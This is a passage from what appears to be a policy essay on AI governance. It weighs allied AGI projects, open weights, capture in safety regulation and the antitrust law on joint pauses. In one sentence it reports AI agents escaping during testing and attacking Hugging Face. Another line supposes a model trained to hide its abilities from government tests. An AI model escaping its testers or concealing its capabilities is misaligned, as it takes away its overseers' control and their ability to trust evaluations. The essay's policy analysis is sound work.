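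Several governments could share control of a merged project, so that none of them could easily abuse it. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill take the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, and within five years its satellites covered the globe. The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

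Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only 8.5% from other members, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them permanently.

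MacAskill adapts this design for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits and cheap but restricted access.

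In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a looser partnership of the US government, its allies and leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and one American company leads the work. The partnership would begin with a single pilot training run. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could still legally train their own models, but they would fall behind if they didn't join.

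| Project | American control | Consent needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | 60.1% of votes at first | Another 12.5% of votes for important decisions |
| MacAskill's proposal | 52% of votes | For major decisions, two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Belfield's partnership | US government decides | None, but partners can object or leave |

In MacAskill's plan, the founders' consent matters more than the share of votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. With nine founders, it would still need five others to agree. But MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' separate consent.

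MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, the leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He admits that the United States might refuse the switches. The project would need something like them, because votes alone might stop mattering once the project succeeded. Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement and capped the American share at 40% from 1973, when the United States still needed other countries' cooperation. MacAskill's draft allows up to five years after AGI arrives for a similar renegotiation, but by then the United States might have little need of its partners.

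The draft also bans unapproved training above 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic used less than a tenth of that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the ban would not have covered them, although the project could lower the limit. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now expects AI to speed up AI research less dramatically.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and preventing abuse by its owners. It comes second to a national project for security and last for feasibility, the only quality on which private companies come first. These rankings are his own judgement, and first place for preventing abuse is hard to justify for a partnership in which the US government decides alone. The Netherlands or Taiwan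 could influence its decisions by threatening to leave, because their companies supply essential chips and equipment, but a country that had contributed only money would have much less influence.

Belfield's case also depends on cost. He expected a frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, which almost no company could afford, and said that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals. Those improvements have since happened, and the final training run is now usually a small part of a leading company's spending. Allies might still want to share the cost, but most of the money would go to experiments and serving users.

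### The case for open models

Jeremy Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people with the full model can retrain it, study how it works and use it without limits, while customers get only what the owner allows. If AI became extremely powerful, anyone who wanted to compete would have to train a model, steal one or get a job at a company that had one. Howard fears that licensing would leave the best AI with the rich and the unscrupulous, and that whoever granted the licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

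Howard would regulate how people use models instead of who may develop them. Someone who caused harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass safety checks. He reasons that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this, because OpenAI was only testing its agents when they escaped. Liability does little to deter people who are willing to die in their own attack.

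In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski proposed a more limited form of openness. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons" where scientists could use frontier-scale computing and the best models without joining a private lab. He cites the internet as a precedent, since a few telephone and computer companies might have owned it if its designers had not kept the basic protocols open.

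Konwinski accepts that the commons would never match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. Barnett found that eight chips would have been enough to develop half of the innovations he studied, which gives this hope some support. A commons would be less useful for methods that work well only at a very large scale. It could also let researchers examine dangerous models without releasing them to everyone, but it would then have to decide whom to admit, which would make it a gatekeeper too.

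The largest show of support for open models was an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. They ask the US government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing.

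Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and several cloud companies sell the chips or computing that open models run on. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI also signed, although most of their models are closed, and Anthropic did not. Signing was easy for companies with closed models because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing weights. Eight of the eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing also signed, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Their support is more telling because they had benefited from restricted access to Mythos and still opposed restricting open models.

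### Strengthening defences instead

The Stimson Center would put money and political effort into defence rather than restricting models, because it expects models as capable as Mythos to spread anyway. It recommends faster repair of software flaws and systems that detect intruders by their unusual behaviour, which work even if nobody knows the flaw the intruder used. The Trump administration, however, proposed cutting the budget of the country's main cybersecurity agency by $700 million for 2027, which is 175 times what Anthropic promised to donate to open-source security.

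The slow repairs in Project Glasswing support the Stimson Center's diagnosis. But they do not show that defence can replace restricting access, because maintainers still needed time to make repairs before attackers had the same tool.

Defence is much harder in biology than in software, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case. He therefore rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

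Open weights carry an added risk because nobody can recall them. Even the letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Releasing weights warrants more caution than offering access, because a mistaken release could be permanent, while users lose some months of access if a restriction proves mistaken.

Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them. He supports safety tests for all highly capable models. Anthropic sells only closed models and would gain from limits on its open competitors, but a ban on Chinese models would have helped it more than these tests.

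### Does openness only move power to the owners of chips?

Amodei made a different objection in a post on X on 15 August 2026. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI tends to concentrate power, regardless of regulation, because models improve with more resources. Amodei wrote that open weights help somewhat, but "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He thinks fair institutions can spread power better, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. Fortune (2026) adds that he does not expect this tendency to leave only one or a few companies.

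Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July, is a good test because it was the largest open-weight model so far. Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that it has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time. This reduces the calculations for each answer, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) use two such servers.

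| Task | Chips |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 |
| Serve many users, as its developer recommends | 64 or more |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | About 29,000 |
| Serve all of OpenAI's users at the end of 2025 | About 870,000 |

The second figure comes from Northflank, another cloud company. The training figure assumes 70 million chip-hours and leaves out all the experiments before the final run. The last figure is half of the 1.74 million chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, that OpenAI was using in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives that total and found that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users that year.

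Running a strong model therefore requires far less concentration of resources than training one. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 of them cost about $560,000 a year. That is too much for a household but affordable for a university, a large hospital or a small country's government. These institutions could keep using the model even if every frontier company refused to serve them, and smaller organisations could share a copy. Amodei's argument is weak when the goal is independence from a supplier.

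Open weights would not equalise the total amount of work that organisations can get from AI. At 16 chips per copy, the chips OpenAI used to serve customers could have run about 54,000 copies of Kimi K3, while a university with 16 chips could run one. Two organisations with the same weights would have very different power if one could put thousands of times as many AI workers on research, lobbying or hacking. Users of open weights also don't decide which models are developed next. If the few organisations that can afford frontier training stopped publishing their weights, everyone else would be left with ageing models.

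Amodei expects the power to move more or less to the frontier labs, and perhaps to hardware providers. Based on 2025 figures, it would have moved mainly to cloud and technology companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024. The five leading Western labs, two of which belong to Google and Meta, used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million chips in operation, or 38%.

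However, the labs' share is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. That figure is probably too high, since chipmakers and investors may not keep up, but if the projection is even partly right, Amodei's claim would become more accurate.

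His two objections to open weights also conflict. If a dangerous model runs on a few chips, publishing it gives real power to both ordinary organisations and terrorists. If it needs a vast data centre, neither terrorists nor most other people can use it. Kimi K3 is close to the first case, since renting 16 chips for a day would cost about $1,500 and one copy may be enough to attack a company's network. The case against publishing the most dangerous models therefore depends much more on misuse than on who owns the chips.

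### When each arrangement comes out best

The comparison below assumes competent management, which is generous to all four arrangements.

| | A few companies | One national project | An allied project | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safeguards limit it, with gaps | Easiest to limit | Easy to limit if members agree | Users can remove safeguards |
| Racing | Strong without a common rule | None at home, perhaps more abroad | Less among allies, perhaps more with China | Followers can catch up sooner |
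| Theft | Several targets | One prized target, with state protection | One prized target, with more people to vet | Nothing left to steal once published |
| Abuse of power | Rivals, staff and courts restrain it | Greatest danger | Depends on whether allies have a real veto | Hard to cut users off, but chip owners can do more |
| Main beneficiaries | Owners and paying customers | The state and its contractors | Member countries | Anyone with enough chips, and those who sell them |

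A few private companies are the best choice if their models stay close enough in capability for each company to check the others, and if a common rule keeps them from racing. This mutual checking is their main advantage in preventing abuse of power, but they may be less safe than a public project if no rule limits the race.

A national project makes sense if theft by foreign states is the greatest danger and only government security can prevent it. The country would also need courts and a legislature strong enough to restrain a president who controlled the project. A project run jointly with allies would be better if the allies held real vetoes, but they would have to negotiate these early, while the United States still needed their chips, equipment and staff.

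Open weights are best for abilities that help defenders at least as much as attackers, or whose misuse would cause limited and repairable harm. This covers most of what people do with AI, but not help with making pathogens. It may also cover today's hacking abilities once people have fixed the flaws those abilities can find.

In late 2026 several leading companies were close together, and open models were some months behind them. This was a reason to keep several developers and to publish most models once their dangers were understood. If one company pulled far ahead, the choice would be between a private monopoly and a public one, and Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to merging would be much weaker.

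## Do safety rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to benefit the companies they regulate instead of the public. In AI, the leading companies could obtain rules so demanding that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, or rules so weak that they restrain nobody but still give the companies official approval. In October 2026, a safety bill drafted by Anthropic drew complaints of both kinds within a few days.

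### How a rule can favour large companies

Some costs of following a rule are the same for every company. Suppose a new law forces every AI developer to spend $20 million a year (an invented figure) on testing, legal advice and security. That would take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies below $500 million are exempt |
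|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% | None |

The largest company in the table earns about as much as Anthropic did in mid-2026. Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the share the largest company pays.

The exemption protects small companies but lowers the profits of those that grow just past the revenue limit. If a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, passing $500 million in revenue cuts its profit from $50 million to $30 million, and its revenue has to reach $700 million before its profit recovers. Some companies may prefer to stay below the limit. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws begin to apply.

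Delays also hurt small companies more. A start-up with $90 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would use up a third of its money during a 90-day review. A large company would lose some sales but could keep paying its staff with revenue from the models it already sells.

Leading companies get their least visible advantage from rules that require what they already do. A company that has published safety reports for years can meet a legal duty to publish them at little extra cost, while a newcomer has to hire people to write its first one. Rules written for models that companies run on their own servers can also be impossible for other developers to follow. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot comply with a law that requires it to be able to withdraw the model.

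### What California and the White House require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. ZwillGen, a law firm, says they must all publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

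These companies write their own frameworks, so they largely decide what they have to do. No official approves a model before release. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, and one with $500 million in about 17 hours. The bill's requirements are too light to shut out many rivals, and because the maximum fine is fixed, the largest companies have the least reason to obey.

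The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. These reviews may matter soon, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than the law's threshold.

The federal approach depends on what a model can do. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.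 The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A capability test is fairer to small companies than a revenue limit, because it treats equally weak models the same regardless of how rich their developers are. Keeping the threshold secret removes some of this benefit, because developers have to ask the government whether their models are covered. Companies that already work with defence agencies will find that easier than a start-up whose staff have no security clearances.

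The industry helped to weaken the order. President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final order's shorter review helps start-ups that are short of cash but gives testers a third of the time to find dangers.

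### What the leading companies proposed

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules. Anthropic's plan (2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with access to their best models and unredacted reports.

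A government agency could then seek fines or a ban on new models, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to go to court, or be allowed to act only on a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft, and asks for protection against political favouritism.

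The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed what appears to be OpenAI's plan under the title *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan would require frontier models to be tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline protects a small developer from waiting indefinitely, but it also means a company could benefit from keeping CAISI short of money.

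Google wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The idea came from an April proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it in a personal essay in July. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI and law, quotes him as wanting the body to be funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would devise tests to decide which models count as frontier.

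Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that submission could later become a condition for selling them. The article also describes an idea from Sam Altman of OpenAI for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to markets and frontier models to make them comply.

FINRA is an imperfect model for such a small industry. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget. A frontier AI body might depend on five or six companies for nearly all its money. If contributions were voluntary, one large company could weaken the body by threatening to leave. Compulsory fees would reduce that danger, but the body would still need technical staff, many of whom would come from the companies and hope to return. The model also faces a legal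 difficulty, because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to an industry body of this type (Fortune, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter for technology investors, explains that companies would have to assess a model as soon as they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine it. The government could stop a training run as well as a release if a model became too capable for its safeguards.

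Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, so the legal limit would make it wait at least four times as long.

| Rule or proposal | Who is covered | Who decides | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Companies write their frameworks; the state can seek penalties | Developers of smaller models |
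| June executive order | Volunteers whose models are strong at hacking | The NSA's director sets the threshold | Anyone who declines |
| Anthropic, June | Developers above 10²⁵ operations and a revenue or spending limit | Independent evaluators, then an agency or a court | Developers below either limit |
| OpenAI, June | Frontier models before release | CAISI tests; the developer decides on release | Models below the frontier |
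| Hassabis, July | Models that reach a capability benchmark | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Weaker models, and at first anyone who declines |
| Amodei, November | Frontier models, including internal ones | An agency or its licensed testers | Models below the frontier |

### The charge of capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that the rules create fixed costs which a big lab can absorb, especially if it sells only one family of models (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also thinks the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

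The burden of testing depends on how many models a company releases as well as on its size. Suppose testing costs $1 million per model. A lab with revenue of $50 billion that releases five models a year pays $5 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. A company that earns $50 million by adapting 20 models for different customers pays $20 million, or 40% of its revenue. Sacks is right if a law counts each adapted model as a new frontier model. If the law covers only models with dangerous abilities, or exempts small developers as Anthropic's June plan does, most of these companies pay nothing.

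Sacks had made a related complaint in October, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning's forecast does suggest that many more models will pass that threshold by the end of 2028. But the June plan, from which Anthropic derived the bill, would cover a start-up that passed the threshold only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

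Developers of open-weight models have a better case that safety rules would put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's plan would judge a model's risk with its deployed safeguards in place. A closed model could pass because classifiers block dangerous requests. An equally capable open-weight model would probably fail, since users can remove its safeguards. This difference is justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. For less serious risks, it would give closed models a legal advantage even though few users need the protection.

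Some supporters of regulation distrust the companies' role in writing it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

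The opposite complaint is that Anthropic asked for too little. Under its draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that officials should be able to stop a model at once and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He also notes that the government's case would depend on an evaluator chosen by the lab. To him, the draft looked like Anthropic putting its business first.

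Mowshowitz's objection also applies to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A company could accept a weak federal rule to escape stronger state ones. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted preemption only as part of a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the draft so that states kept a larger role. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

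### Do thresholds help challengers?

In August, Amodei answered the general charge that safety rules protect the leading companies, writing on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. SB 53's heavier duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the federal tests he favours are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. Anthropic's preferred way of slowing AI would limit the best models while letting others catch up.

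Applying safety rules only above a threshold of dangerous ability protects small companies, but it does less for companies close behind the leaders. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and must wait three months after reaching the threshold. If its follower never has to wait, the lead shrinks to three months. If the follower also has to wait three months when it reaches the same point, the lead returns to six. The threshold therefore helps the follower only for a while, unless later companies can pass it more easily.

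Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than the companies that followed. Later applicants were approved faster partly because the regulator had published objective guidelines. That supports Amodei, since regulation slowed the pioneers most. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they could not afford the wait. Earlier studies of drugs found an advantage for pioneers, so the effect depends on how a regulator works.

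Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to what Sacks fears, because it applies to companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring visits. One week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15% relative to other visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

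The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A law can increase concentration by making customers cautious as well as by imposing compliance costs. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI company that has passed official tests to one that the law exempts from them.

The GDPR also discouraged newcomers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of them to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

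Neither result carries over directly to frontier AI. One person can publish an app, so even a modest legal cost can determine whether it gets published. A frontier developer already needs a great deal of money. An extra $20 million is only 2% of a $1 billion research budget, and chips are a far larger obstacle. The GDPR studies are a better guide to what would happen to the thousands of businesses that adapt AI models if a law covered them too.

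The evidence supports Sacks's view of broad rules with fixed costs and Amodei's view of rules that exempt small companies. It does not show that exemptions would let a fourth or fifth company catch up with the leaders.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Only SB 53 and a few similar state laws were binding in the United States. Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, both of which Anthropic supported. The federal review remained formally voluntary, though officials had kept Fable offline for 18 days in June under export law.

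VandeHei and Allen report that by 2 December Congress had passed no law in response to the companies' appeals. The most developed bill in the House was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had negotiated over several months. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Obernolte had long looked for a Democrat who would accept overriding state AI laws.

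Hassabis had hoped his FINRA-like body would be operating before the end of the year. In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but no such body was operating by early December. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks choosing the type of institution was never the difficult part.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects President Trump's veto to limit Democrats to light rules. That would make it harder for the leading companies to shut out small rivals with regulation, but easier for them to get a weak federal law that overrides state laws.

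### What keeps a rule from entrenching the leaders

The most useful safeguard is to decide who must be tested separately from who pays for the tests. Anthropic's June plan exempts small developers from both testing and payment. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million, so a company with little revenue could pay for several, stay below the plan's $1 billion spending limit, and release a dangerous model without any mandatory test. A levy of 0.04% of revenue would take $20 million from a company with $50 billion in revenue and $20,000 from one with $50 million. A public tester could use the money to examine every model that shows signs of dangerous ability, whoever made it.

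Developers should not choose their own evaluators, because they may look for the most lenient one. Anthropic's plan recognises this risk and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but only as an option, mainly for high-stakes cases. Random assignment would be better as the normal rule, because a lenient report helps the largest companies most.

Fines should grow with revenue, as they would under Anthropic's plan, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million. Duties should also increase gradually with a company's size, so that no firm has a reason to keep its revenue just below $500 million.

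A law should specify the result a developer must achieve and let the developer choose the method. For example, it could require that a model give no meaningful help with making a pathogen, even after users have tried to remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model could meet this standard with classifiers, while the developer of an open-weight model could train it without the dangerous material, if that proves reliable. A law that required classifiers would exclude the open-weight developer, however safe its model was.

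Finally, developers need to know the standard before they invest. The government has good reason to keep the exact hacking test questions secret, since a company could train its model to hide what it can do. It could still publish the level of ability that triggers a review, the deadline for a decision and the grounds for appeal. A start-up could then plan for the review, and outsiders could check whether officials had treated it the same as Anthropic or OpenAI.

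## May rival companies agree to slow down together?

The leading AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for Congress. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule lowered the risk of catastrophe far more than restraint by one company did, so an agreement could be very valuable. But rivals who agree to hold back their products are doing what a cartel does, and American law has banned cartels since 1890.

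### The offers to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

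Nobody could yet carry out such checks, so the offer did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. It was still more practical than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed that letter, but no lab paused, since none could be confident its rivals would follow.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was more cautious. More than 1,200 AI workers signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan reports that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming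 "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

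### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that stops development on its own does not break it, even if its rivals later stop for their own reasons.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the whole promise might therefore create an illegal agreement.

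Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They condemn a few kinds outright, including fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output, because these almost always harm customers. Under this approach, called the per se rule, a court does not consider the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

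A joint pause looks like a limit on output, such as an agreement among oil producers to pump less, which makes their customers pay more. When AI companies agree to hold back better models, their customers pay the same price for a worse product than they would have had under competition.

The companies could ask for the rule of reason instead. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement, in a 1984 case about college sport, that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. But the Court used the rule of reason in that case, because teams cannot play each other unless they agree on some rules. The college association still lost. AI companies would have a weaker claim to the rule of reason, since they have sold models for years without agreeing on when to release them.

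### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend their agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an ethical code that banned competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its field is too dangerous.

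An AI company would have to make much the same argument. It could say that shared tests lead to better and safer products, a benefit courts can count, but that reasoning doesn't work well for a promise to release nothing.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies, so customers' choices cannot protect them. But a faulty bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court in 1978. I don't expect a company's lawyers to rely on this argument.

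Judges have good reason to be suspicious of safety arguments. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its meeting. The plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court let a verdict against the largest steel-pipe maker stand.

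Antitrust penalties make companies cautious. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. Suppose a pause made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months (invented figures). Customers would lose $240 million and be owed $720 million in damages, and they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. In criminal cases, managers can also go to prison for up to ten years.

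### The first lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit in California against the companies that run these services. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the essay and the replies to it formed an agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the July letter, which mentions "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

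The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a rule that would reduce competition. The July letter asks the government to act, so it is poor evidence of a cartel.

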